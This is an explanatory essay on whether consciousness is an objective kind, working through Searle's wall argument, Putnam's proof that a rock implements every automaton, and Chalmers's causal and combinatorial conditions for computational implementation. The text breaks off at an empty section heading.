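# Is consciousness an objective kind or a category we draw? Searle's wall argument and the computational theory of consciousness

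## What does it mean to ask whether consciousness is objective?

Phenomenal consciousness, or consciousness for short, means having experiences. A state of a system is conscious when there is something it is like for the system to be in it, as there is when someone tastes wine, has a toothache or dreams. The wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses it as his working definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, with the examples that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, and from self-consciousness, since a dog with a sore paw can feel pain without thinking of itself as the one in pain.

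People who wonder whether a bat, a newborn child or a machine is conscious usually assume that the question has an answer whether or not anyone finds it. Seth says explicitly that there is a fact of the matter, and that no social or linguistic consensus determines it. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) mention the question of whether there is such a fact, but set it aside. One reason for doubt starts from the widely held theory that consciousness is a matter of running the right computation. If the computation a system runs depends on how somebody describes the system, then perhaps its consciousness does too. To assess this argument, we need to know what a computation is and what it takes for a physical thing to run one.

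### A lamp as a computer

The Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. A finite-state automaton is a simpler abstract machine with a finite list of internal states, a list of possible inputs and often a list of outputs. For each pair of current state and input, it has a rule that gives the next state and any output. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) writes such a rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that a machine in state S with input I goes to state S′ and gives output O′.

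A table lamp with a push switch is one of the simplest cases. One push turns it on and the next turns it off. The corresponding automaton has two states, two inputs, two outputs and four rules.

| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | NO PUSH | OFF | DARK |
| OFF | PUSH | ON | LIGHT |
| ON | NO PUSH | ON | LIGHT |
| ON | PUSH | OFF | DARK |

Nothing in these rules is about copper, springs or electricity. To connect the rules to the lamp on the desk, we need a mapping, which assigns formal states to physical states. Inside the switch, a catch holds two metal contacts either together or apart. We can count contacts together as ON, contacts apart as OFF, a finger on the button as PUSH and a glowing bulb as LIGHT.

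It is easy to map the states of a physical system to those of a computation. We can label a pebble ON when it is warm in the afternoon and OFF when it is cold at night, but pressing the pebble does not warm it, so it does not implement a switch that turns on when pressed. Chalmers requires more than labels for a physical system to implement a computation, that is, to perform it. On his definition, a system P implements an automaton M if some mapping f meets the following condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M. If P is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and to produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

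The lamp meets this causal condition because the button works the catch, the catch moves the contacts, and the contacts switch the current. If the lamp is unplugged, it no longer meets the condition, because pushing the button doesn't produce light. The switch still implements a smaller automaton with the same two states and no outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether causal conditions of this kind are enough for implementation.

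### Why consciousness might be a computation

A retractable ballpoint pen implements the same automaton as the lamp. Pressing the end pushes the point out, and pressing it again retracts it. A plastic cam serves as the catch, and the exposed point corresponds to the light being on. The same computation can run in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The philosopher John Searle collected more elaborate examples from other writers in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Philip Johnson-Laird described computers made of cogs and levers, or of water pipes. Ned Block described logic gates in which a leashed cat pulls a gate open by straining towards a mouse, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined pigeons whose pecking implements a Turing machine.

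Computational functionalism is the view that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Much of its appeal comes from multiple realizability. If a neuron contributes to a mind only by firing at certain times and triggering certain other neurons, then a component made of another material that fired at the same times and had the same effects would contribute just as much. There would be no need to find a special ingredient in brain tissue, and a creature with a very different chemistry from ours could still have experiences. According to Searle, the view also attracted cognitive scientists because they could hope to explain a mental process by its program without first working out the details of the brain. He thought that examples of computers made of cats or pigeons should have worried them, because the view implies that enough cats,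 mice and cheese would make something that functions just like a brain.

The view is neutral on whether the mind is physical. *Three axes of consciousness*, an essay by one of the researchers who proposed a set of indicators of consciousness in AI systems, separates that question from the question of which level of description the laws of consciousness hold at. A dualist thinks experience is something over and above matter, but can consistently think that it accompanies certain algorithms wherever they run, in neurons or in chips, as Chalmers does.

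### Three senses of "subjective"

Calling consciousness subjective can be a truism or a startling claim. Searle (1998) begins with the truism in *How to study consciousness scientifically*. His lower back pain exists only as he experiences it, whereas a mountain or a hydrogen atom exists whether or not anyone experiences it. All conscious states are by nature subjective in this sense.

People also call a claim subjective when they mean that it is a matter of opinion. The claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is true or false regardless of anyone's preferences, but Searle thinks no objective test could establish that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. The claim that Searle has a back pain is like the one about Rembrandt's birth, because he either has the pain or he does not. He concludes that there can be an objective science of things that exist only as someone experiences them.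 However, his account of objectivity conflates whether a claim is true regardless of people's attitudes with whether people can verify it. Nobody else can feel his pain, but a claim that is hard to check may still be true or false, so the difficulty of finding out about bats does not make their experience a matter of opinion.

Money is subjective in yet another way. Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, calls a thing observer-relative when its existence depends on human attitudes, and his list includes property, marriage, universities and summer vacations. A banknote's mass is intrinsic, because the note has that mass whether or not anyone describes, uses or interprets it, but the note is money only because people treat it as money. Observer-relative facts need not be matters of opinion, since a shopkeeper who believes that valid banknotes are worthless is mistaken. Searle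 makes the same point about software when he says it is an objective fact that he is writing with Word, even though the machine contains a Word program only relative to the people who use it.

A pain can exist only when someone feels it and still be objective in the other two senses. The sufferer has it whatever anyone thinks, and it hurts even if nobody treats it as a pain. Searle believes the same of consciousness in general. The dispute is over whether he is right, or whether an observer's interpretation, or a choice about how to use the word "conscious", helps settle which systems have experiences.

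That choice of words also raises a question about kinds. Gold is a natural kind, a grouping that reflects real shared structure. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains the metal's colour, density and resistance to tarnish. Someone who finds a few of these properties in a lump can predict the others, but can also be wrong about whether it is gold, as many prospectors were about pyrite. By contrast, we call a plant a weed because gardeners do not want it, so the same dandelion is a weed in a lawn and a crop in a salad grower's field. A botanist who knows only that a plant is a weed can predict almost nothing about its leaves or roots.

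A category can be observer-independent without being a natural kind. Whether a stone weighs more than a kilogram doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but people chose to draw the line at one kilogram, and nothing else of interest changes at that weight. Consciousness could be a category of this sort, in which case brains would have all their properties intrinsically, but we would have decided where among those properties to draw the boundary. Searle expects consciousness to turn out more like water. People could identify water as the clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain long before chemists identified it as H₂O, and he thinks the study of consciousness is still at that earlier stage. For the comparison to hold, brains must have some structure that is related to experience as H₂O is to the liquid in lakes, and nobody has found one yet.

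### The argument and the ways out of it

The case for thinking that consciousness is observer-relative has two premises.

1. Whether a system is conscious depends on which computation it runs.
2. Which computation a system runs depends on how someone reads its physical states.
3. Therefore, whether a system is conscious depends on how someone reads its physical states.

The conclusion implies that consciousness, like money, depends on interpreters. Without them, there would be no fact about whether a system was conscious. Some opinions could still be better than others, since there might be settled conventions for interpreting systems, as there are for banknotes. The best-known support for premise 2 is Searle's claim that, under a suitable description, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor.

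Premise 1 is somewhat stronger than computational functionalism. A functionalist of the kind defined above holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but can allow that other things are enough too. Premise 1 adds that nothing else would settle whether a system is conscious. Premise 2 is easy to confuse with a weaker claim, that a system runs every computation some possible reading would find in it, whether or not anybody does the reading. Together with premise 1, the weaker claim implies that minds are everywhere. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, traces this consequence from a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If the proof worked and the right computation sufficed for a mind, a rock would have one, and functionalists would have to give up their theory or accept an extreme panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present in everything.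 The rock's mind would still be objective, because it wouldn't depend on anyone's reading. Step 3 therefore requires the stronger claim that there is no computation in the system until somebody reads one into it. Searle holds this, except where a conscious person is carrying out the computation, as when someone adds two and two.

Searle accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 1. He holds that consciousness is intrinsic to certain nervous systems and computation is observer-relative, so consciousness cannot consist in computation. He treats step 3 as impossible because it leads to a regress. Money can depend on people's attitudes because people have attitudes before there is any money. But if the consciousness of the people doing the reading also depended on a reading, someone else would have to supply that reading, and so on without end. Searle instead gives a biological account, in which brain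 processes cause consciousness much as the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid. He cannot say which processes do it, and he allows that some other chemistry might do it too. One can also reject premise 1 without taking a position on premise 2. Seth argues that consciousness may depend on features of the brain that fall outside Turing's model of computation, such as continuous electromagnetic fields and the exact timing of signals.

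Chalmers keeps the tie between mind and computation and denies premise 2. He grants that a physical object usually runs many computations at once, that there is in general no such thing as *the* computation it performs, and that which one a person attends to depends on that person's interests. But he argues that whether the object runs a given computation is objective, because the causal conditions for that computation either hold or fail. This is enough for a functionalist, because if some computation C is sufficient for consciousness, it matters only whether the brain runs C, not what else it runs. The reply works only if the conditions are objective and strict enough that walls and rocks fail them. Because the conditions must be objective, Chalmers does not exclude awkward mappings for using "unnatural" physical states. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that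 could justify excluding them.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts something close to the conclusion. In Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, he calls consciousness a "definitional category" into which we sort minds. He compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Whether the rock is a table depends on us, though its shape and hardness do not. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* develops the idea, describing the world as a single whole in which some processes are more elaborate and self-reflective than others, rather than as unconscious matter with conscious minds moving about in it. An obvious difficulty is that a toothache seems to hurt however anyone defines consciousness. Searle holds that consciousness has no gap between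 appearance and reality, so if it seems to me that I am conscious, then I am. Tomasik's view also matters in practice to anyone who shares his concern with suffering, because whether the category extends to insects or digital minds becomes partly a decision.

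## What does Searle's wall argument claim?

Searle used the wall in his 1990 address as a brief illustration in a longer argument against cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. He expanded the address into chapter 9 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Cognitivism is weaker than what he calls strong AI, the view that having a mind is nothing more than having a program, but stronger than the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. Searle accepts the claim about simulation, since computers can also simulate the weather and the New York stock market.

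Searle traces the appeal of cognitivism to two ideas from mathematical logic. One is the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. The other is Turing's proof that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other Turing machine. A person and a calculator can do long division by the same algorithm, though only the person does it consciously. So the brain may run algorithms for seeing or understanding speech without our being aware of them, and scientists could discover them, as they discovered that the heart is a pump. Searle asks what kind of fact about the brain they would be discovering.

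### From many materials to any wall

Turing described a machine that writes 0s and 1s on a tape, but a home computer has no digits or tape inside. Engineers count one voltage as 0 and another as 1, and they could have done the reverse. So, Searle says, we find out whether an object is a digital computer by looking for states that we could treat as 0s and 1s.

Cognitive scientists see nothing odd in this. They reason that computers can be made from many materials, just as carburettors can be made from brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor or a thermostat has to produce a particular physical effect, such as mixing air with fuel, and this limits what it can be made from. On the textbook definition, however, something is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states in the right way, so its physics matters only because it has to provide enough states and changes between them.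 Since we can describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s, Searle concludes that the reasoning behind multiple realizability also leads to universal realizability, the claim that any sufficiently complex physical system implements any computation. The brain would then be a computer only in the sense that the liver, the solar system and the state of Kansas are, and calling it one would not explain how it works.

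Multiple realizability implies that many materials can implement a computation, but not that every object does. To reach that stronger conclusion, Searle has to assume that implementation requires only an assignment of 0s and 1s. Under Chalmers's causal condition, the lamp and the ballpoint pen qualify, but the pebble does not.

A wall contains so many moving molecules that Searle thinks some pattern in their movements is isomorphic to the formal structure of WordStar. This means we could pair the states WordStar passes through as it runs with states of the wall, so that every step in the program corresponds to a step in the wall. He infers that the wall is running WordStar, and that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs. He does not construct the pairing or prove that one exists, though Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim in 1988.

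Searle's claim is weaker in his 1990 address than in his book. In the address, he says that for any program there is "some sufficiently complex object" with a description under which it implements the program. This would be true even if only desktop computers had ever run WordStar, so it gives no reason to think that a wall runs it. In the book, he says the same of "any sufficiently complex object", which includes the wall if it is complex enough. He probably meant the stronger claim all along, because the address already contains both the wall and the warning about universal realizability. But the stronger claim is much harder to defend, since one complex object that failed to run one program would refute it, unless Searle could say that the object was not complex enough.

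### What a stricter definition would change

Searle does not rely on the wall argument. In the address, he says it is "probably possible" to block universal realizability by tightening the definition of computation. In the book, he drops the "probably" and adds that he does not consider the problem serious. He notes that programmers and engineers treat it as a quirk of Turing's definitions. Drawing on unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, he suggests that a more realistic definition would require causal relations among the program's states and a mechanism that is situated in the real world and that people can program and control.

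The book adds that under such a definition, a matching pattern would no longer be enough. The system would also need a causal structure that supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. When a typist presses A and a word processor displays an A, it is also true that pressing B would have displayed a B. Matching the wall's molecules to one session of typing does not establish what they would have done if the typist had pressed another key.

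Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, calls the argument from the wall Searle's trivialisation argument and separates it from his observer-relativity argument, which Preston considers more fundamental. The observer-relativity argument makes Searle's main claim, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, and this claim stands even if walls do not run WordStar. Syntax here means the formal side of symbols, the shapes and rules that a machine can work with while ignoring what the symbols mean. An A in ink and an A in chalk are chemically different, but they are the same symbol because readers treat them as the same. A defender of cognitivism could avoid the word "symbol" and speak only of physical states and the transitions between them. Searle thinks this doesn't help, because a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role or interpretation that somebody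 assigns to it.

### Chairs, bathtubs and programs

Searle accepts that there are patterns in nature, and he grants that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that is isomorphic to the workings of vi, the text-editing program on his computer. But he thinks that having such a pattern is not enough to function as a computation. Similarly, explorers might find chair-shaped rocks on an uninhabited island and could sit on them, but the rocks would not have functioned as chairs before anyone used or regarded them that way.

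Searle thinks no physical system computes until somebody uses it or interprets it as computing, however tightly a definition of computation restricts which systems qualify. This claim is compatible with strict limits on what can run WordStar. People cannot use just anything as a chair or a bathtub, and Searle says that some physical systems lend themselves to computational use much better than others, which is why we build computers.

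Functionalists can also use the chair analogy. If a rock can have the shape of a chair before anyone sits on it, a brain can have the causal structure of a program before anyone interprets it. Functionalists could say that this structure is what matters for consciousness, and let Searle keep the word "computation" for structures that somebody interprets. Searle replies in the book that we can discover such patterns, since the brain "has more patterns than anybody needs". But he denies that finding one, even one with the right causal connections and counterfactuals, would explain how the brain produces a visual experience. This denial is a claim about what explains experience rather than about observers, so it needs separate support.

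### The reader in the head

If computation needs an interpreter, then a brain that computes needs one too. Searle accuses cognitive scientists of tacitly assuming a homunculus, a little man inside the head who uses the brain as a computer. David Marr, for example, described vision as a process that turns a two-dimensional array on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asks who reads the description. An ordinary computer doesn't raise this problem, because its user reads the output.

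The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed eliminating the homunculus by replacing it with a team of stupider ones, then each of those with others stupider still. Searle illustrates this with a machine that multiplies six by eight. It multiplies by adding six to itself seven times, and it adds by converting the numbers to binary and applying a simple rule. The bottom level consists only of switches that flip between two positions, which takes no intelligence. Searle objects that something still has to make one position a 0 and the other a 1. But this is a problem only for someone who already agrees that computation needs an interpreter. On Chalmers's definition, the switches compute if they affect one another in the right way, whether or not anyone reads them.

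Searle also argues that programs have no causal powers of their own. He thinks the voltages in a computer cause everything it does, because the 0s and 1s exist only "in the eyes of the beholder". But when a person consciously does long division, following the rules causes her to write what she writes. Searle admits he then has to explain why it sounds like an ordinary causal explanation to say that pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi and not its rival emacs. He compares this to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. Such explanations refer indirectly to the intentions of a programmer or an author, and the brain has no programmer or author.

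He adds that researchers stop looking for a program once they understand the biology. For example, in a study of the frog's eye, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues (1959) described nerve fibres that fire when a sharp edge moves into view and stops, and keep firing while it stays there. Searle says he has never heard anyone object that this describes only the hardware. Similarly, nobody thinks typewriters work by running word-processing software, although a word processor simulates a typewriter very well.

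These examples show that a simulation need not explain the thing it simulates, but not that programs are unreal. A program may add nothing to the causal powers of its hardware. But Searle holds that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, caused by the behaviour of neurons, and he doesn't conclude that conscious decisions have no effects. To treat programs differently, he has to assume that they exist only relative to an interpreter. The objection from causal powers therefore depends on his claim about syntax and gives it no independent support.

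### How the argument differs from the Chinese Room

Searle had already attacked the computer model of the mind in 1980 with the Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows the steps of a program for answering questions in Chinese. His answers could pass for those of a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. Searle concludes that syntax is not enough for meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, probably no other philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test has attracted as much discussion. One objection, the robot reply, is that the symbols could have meaning if cameras and limbs connected the program to the world.

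The Chinese Room argument claims that syntax does not yield meaning, and it takes for granted that a computer has a syntax. By 1990, Searle thought this assumption was a mistake and that he should have seen it ten years earlier. His new claim was that physics does not yield syntax. The man in the room still computes by this new standard, because he consciously follows the rules.

The later argument is also more ambitious. Preston points out that even if the Chinese Room shows that computation is not sufficient for thought, thought might still require it. Searle intends the later argument to rule out that possibility too. He says that cognitivism "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because the question whether the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense. In the book, he offers two readings of the question and finds both trivial. On the first, the answer is yes, because we can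 assign a computational interpretation to the brain, as we can to anything. On the second, the answer is no, because the brain's processes are not intrinsically computational, and nothing is except a conscious agent deliberately working through a computation. But the question does have a clear sense on the second reading, and cognitivism is false if Searle is right.

### Why Searle thinks consciousness is not computation

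Searle still classes consciousness as an intrinsic feature, like mass, though he classes computation as observer-relative, like being a bathtub. In the introduction to *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he writes that many philosophers and cognitive scientists have things backwards when they treat computation as a basic feature of the world and try to reduce consciousness to it or explain it away.

Searle calls his account of the mind biological naturalism. It holds that brain processes cause mental phenomena, which are themselves features of the brain and as much a part of our natural history as digestion or cell division. When Searle sees a car coming towards him, light hits his retina and sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a visual experience. A computer model of vision might instead print a sentence about a car, which somebody else would have to read. Dennett, in his *Review of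 Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), calls Searle's view of consciousness highly idiosyncratic because it requires science to make room for something that exists subjectively, alongside the objective things science otherwise deals with.

We can set out the argument as follows.

1. Consciousness is intrinsic. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on how anyone outside it interprets it.
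2. Computation is observer-relative. A physical system performs a computation only if someone interprets its states as computational, unless it is a conscious agent working through the steps.
3. Therefore, consciousness is not computation.

The argument is valid because a property cannot both depend and not depend on an outside interpretation, and it does not use the wall example. The exception for conscious agents does not help the computational theory, since they must be conscious before they can work through the steps.

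But computational functionalists can accept this conclusion if they claim only that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Being a bathtub is observer-relative, yet every bathtub has mass. Similarly, everything that runs a certain program might be conscious even if running the program and being conscious are different properties. To rule this out, Searle needs an example of something that runs the program without being conscious. A wall would be one, if we assume that walls have no experiences, but he has conceded that a stricter definition of computation can exclude it. This concession therefore weakens his argument more than he admits. He could turn to the man in the Chinese Room, who lacks the experience of understanding Chinese, but then he would be relying on his older argument.

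Critics have attacked the claim about the wall and both premises. In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz examines Jack Copeland's objections to the claim about the wall. Preston discusses Ronald Endicott's objections to the claim that computation is observer-relative, as well as those of Jeff Coulter and Wes Sharrock.

| Claim | Critic | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A big enough wall runs every program | Copeland | We can label the wall's states only after the event, and the labels do not support counterfactuals |
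| A big enough wall runs every program | Chalmers | Walls fail the causal conditions for implementation |
| Computation is observer-relative | Chalmers | Whether the causal conditions hold is an objective matter |
| Computation is observer-relative | Endicott | Some ways of treating an object are correct |
| Computation is observer-relative | Coulter and Sharrock | Searle gives no clear reason why only properties intrinsic to physics should count as intrinsic |
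| Computation is observer-relative | Preston | A device computes because someone assigned digits to its states, whatever observers now think |
| Consciousness is intrinsic | Tomasik | We decide which systems belong in the category |

Scheutz argues that Copeland's conditions do not exclude walls after all, at least when the computation is a finite-state automaton. He does not side with Searle, but concludes that philosophers still lack an adequate definition of implementation.

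## Can a wall really be mapped onto any program?

Searle only asserts that a mapping exists, but Putnam had already tried to construct one. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he tried to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". "Realization" here means implementation, and an open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock in the sun. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem*, a later paper on the same problem, calls this the strongest and most influential version of Putnam's idea. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

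In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) raises two doubts a reader might have about Searle's wall. The reader might not believe the pattern exists until someone identifies it, or might think that only large objects contain enough activity. Putnam's proof addresses both doubts, because it gives a method for identifying the pattern that also works for small objects.

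### Seven minutes of a rock

Putnam starts with automata that receive no input, so each state has only one possible successor. His example has two states, A and B, each leading to the other, so seven steps give the sequence ABABABA. The physical system can be a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07.

The rock looks the same throughout, but its atoms vibrate and its surroundings warm it, cool it and pull on it. Its maximal state is its complete physical condition at a given moment. The proof relies on Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which holds that an ordinary system is in different maximal states at different times. Putnam argues that this is because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every such system. For example, the moon's pull on a rock changes slightly from one minute to the next.

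Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven stages. Stage s₁ contains every maximal state the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, stage s₂ contains those of the next minute, and so on. He puts the odd-numbered stages into a group a and the even-numbered stages into a group b. He maps a to A and b to B.

| Minute starting at | Stage of the rock | Group | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|
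| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A |

Whenever the automaton changes state, the rock passes from one group to the other. If the rock had been in the same maximal state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both groups, and the mapping would have to label it both A and B. The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior rules this out. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument. He suspects that signals from several sources could sometimes cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state, but a proof limited to systems that never repeat themselves would still be a strong result.

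The method works for any automaton without inputs. For instance, a computer printing a saved letter may pass through millions of states while nobody touches the keyboard. We can divide an hour of a wall's history into the same number of stages and group the stages that correspond to the same state of the computer.

The groups look artificial, since the rock's states at 12:00 and 12:02 have little in common that its state at 12:01 lacks. But Sprevak points out that scientists and engineers often group unlike states. Many different arrangements of molecules count as the same thermal energy, and many different patterns of signals as the same state of a desktop computer. Anyone who wants to exclude Putnam's groups therefore has to explain what is wrong with them in particular. Chalmers does not think it is enough to call them unnatural, so he looks for a different flaw in Putnam's argument.

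### Why one run is not enough

Putnam shows that the rock went from group a to group b on this occasion. Chalmers requires the transition to be lawful, meaning that the rock would go from a to b however it came to be in a. He compares this with gravity, which would not be a law if two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of some unusual circumstance.

The rock fails this test because it is an open system. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have passed through slightly different maximal states, and these might not have belonged to group b or to any other group. Putnam argues that being in a determines the move to b. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at a certain moment and what is acting on its surface. The being can identify the rock's exact state and calculate what it will do next. But the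 calculation also uses information about what will act on the surface during the following minute. Chalmers calls this illegitimate, because Putnam has to show, without using facts about the second minute, that the rock's state in the first minute brings about its state in the second.

Putnam's method also leaves out rules that the automaton does not use on a given run. Suppose that the automaton has three more states, C, D and E, with rules that take C to D and D to E, but that it never reaches them if it starts in A. The method gives these states no physical counterparts. We could choose some arbitrarily, such as being red-hot for C and being under water for D, but the rock would not then follow the rule from C to D, because being red-hot does not cause a rock to go under water.

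Chalmers requires the rule from C to D to be true of what would happen if the rock were in C. This excludes a reading a logician might offer, that the rule holds because the rock is never in C and so never breaks it. Chalmers credits the computer scientist Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run. Similarly, we cannot learn from the record of one chess game how the players would have answered a different opening.

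Putnam had anticipated a related objection, about whether the rock would still have gone into b if it had not been in a. On an influential analysis by the philosopher David Lewis, the answer depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam replied that this kind of similarity is even vaguer than the notion of implementation it was meant to clarify. Chalmers's condition avoids the problem because it covers all situations, or perhaps most, in which the rock is in a, however little they resemble the actual one.

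### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, philosophers at the time generally assumed that requirements of this kind defeated Putnam's argument, and Chalmers's own earlier papers relied on them. But Chalmers then found that he could repair the argument by adding two simple parts to the system. One is a clock, which runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which has many positions and stays in the one it is put in. He proves that any system with both parts implements every finite-state automaton without inputs.

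An automaton with four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A shows how the proof works. We can describe the physical system by two numbers, the state of its clock and the position of its dial. We then assign formal states to these pairs as follows.

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

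Suppose the dial is actually at 1. We label the system's starting point A and fill in the rest of the row by following the automaton's rules. C and D have not come up, so we move on to the row for dial position 2, label its starting point C and follow the rules again. Now every formal state has at least one physical counterpart. A larger automaton might need more dial positions, but it has only finitely many states, so the process ends. Finally, we map the group of pairs labelled A to the formal state A, and do the same for the other letters.

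This mapping meets both of Chalmers's requirements. The transitions are reliable because the clock keeps going whatever happens around it. The unused rules hold too. The dial is at 1, but if the system had been in C, with the clock at 1 and the dial at 2, it would have gone on to D. The rules also determine what should follow the last column, so Chalmers assumes that the clock has infinitely many states, which he thinks is realistic for many systems that change continuously.

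He suggests that a pattern of radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. Sprevak adds that we could simply put a wristwatch inside the system. So if we set a wristwatch into the mortar of Searle's wall, the wall would lawfully implement the automaton for printing the letter, along with every other automaton that has no inputs.

Chalmers concludes that automata of this kind are the wrong tool for describing minds. Such an automaton can only follow a single sequence of states until it repeats, and a clock has enough structure to match that. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could also go through the right sequence of states, but it would not be thinking, because a thinker would have done something different if events had gone differently. (Whether such unused possibilities can matter to experience is a further question.) Adding inputs lets an automaton's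 history branch, and Putnam did not claim that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs. However, Chalmers finds that inputs and outputs still constrain what happens inside the system too little.

### Machines made of parts

In a finite-state automaton, each state is a single label with no internal structure. But the state of a real computer includes the contents of many memory cells, and the state of a brain includes the activity of billions of neurons. Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, in which each state is a list of components. Each component, like a square on a Turing machine's tape, can take a finite number of values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the current values of the components and any input, though often only a few neighbouring components matter.

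A physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) only if each component of the CSA's state corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the CSA's rules require. The regions must follow these rules for every combination of values the components could take, including combinations that never occur.

To see what this changes, suppose two lamps are wired together so that at each tick of a timer, each lamp takes on the state the other just had. If the left lamp is off at first and the right lamp is on, they swap at every tick. If we write 0 for off and 1 for on, their states run 01, 10, 01, 10 and so on. If we label 01 as A and 10 as B, this is Putnam's sequence again.

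We can now try to map the rock onto the two lamps. We divide the rock into a left half and a right half and cut the history of each half into one-minute stages. For the left half, we count odd-numbered stages as off and even-numbered stages as on. For the right half, we do the reverse. The rock then matches the lamps for all seven minutes.

The lamps also obey the rule that if both are off, both stay off. Suppose the left half of the rock had been in its first stage while the right half was in its second. Both halves would have counted as off, so the left half should have stayed off. But if the left half runs through its stages regardless of what the right half does, it would have moved to its second stage, which counts as on.

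No other grouping would help. The left lamp has to take whatever state the right lamp was just in, but the left half of the rock goes into the same next stage either way, and that stage cannot count as both on and off. Putting a wristwatch in each half would fail for the same reason. The rock can match the automaton only if its left half responds to its right half, and it would then have some of the causal structure the automaton describes.

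Chalmers recognises that without the requirement that the components be separate, the conditions for implementing a CSA would be the same as those for an ordinary finite-state automaton. Sprevak shows this with arithmetic. We can turn any list of whole numbers into a single number by using its items as powers of successive primes. The list (1, 2, 1), for example, becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Since 90 has only one factorisation into primes, we can recover the list from it. An automaton whose states are single numbers can therefore go through the same transitions as the CSA, and if it has no inputs, a clock and a dial will implement it.

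### What a false implementation would cost

Chalmers tried to construct a counterexample to his own account, using a system with three parts that contain the strings of symbols a, b and c. When an input I arrives, each part could add it to its own string, so the parts then contain aI, bI and cI. But this fails in the same way as the rock, because the first part's next string does not depend on the other two parts.

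For the mapping to succeed, each part must record what all three parts contained, so the system goes from (a, b, c) to (abcI, abcI, abcI). Different combinations then always lead to different strings, so we can assign each string whatever value the automaton's rules require without ever having to give the same string two values.

But the strings triple in length at every step, even if we ignore the added inputs. A string of length L grows to 3L, then 9L, and after 100 steps to 3¹⁰⁰L, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers remarks that the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Each part needs room to record all three strings, even though all three parts contain the same string after the first step, because the rules must also hold for combinations in which the parts contain different strings.

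The same reasoning applies to a system with any number of parts. If each of n parts can take k values, they have kⁿ possible combinations, so at the next step each part must be able to take kⁿ values. One step later, this becomes (kⁿ)ⁿ, or k to the power n². The space needed to store kᵐ different values is proportional to m, so the system grows by a factor of n at every step. With a billion parts, it would become 10⁸¹ times larger in nine steps, and astronomers usually estimate that the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system, and probably no physically possible one, could pass as an implementation in this way.

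He admits that such a system is still logically possible. How much this matters depends on how computation is tied to minds. If only the laws of nature connect the right computation with a mind, we can't conclude anything about a system that those laws rule out. But if running the computation logically guarantees a mind, the exploding system would have one too.

Chalmers thinks the exploding system does not really implement the automaton, so his definition must be missing a condition. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, instead of a huge collection of unrelated ones. He also considers requiring that the states be causally relevant to what the system does. He develops neither suggestion. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, later proposed another way to limit which physical states can implement computational ones.

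### Are separate regions the right test?

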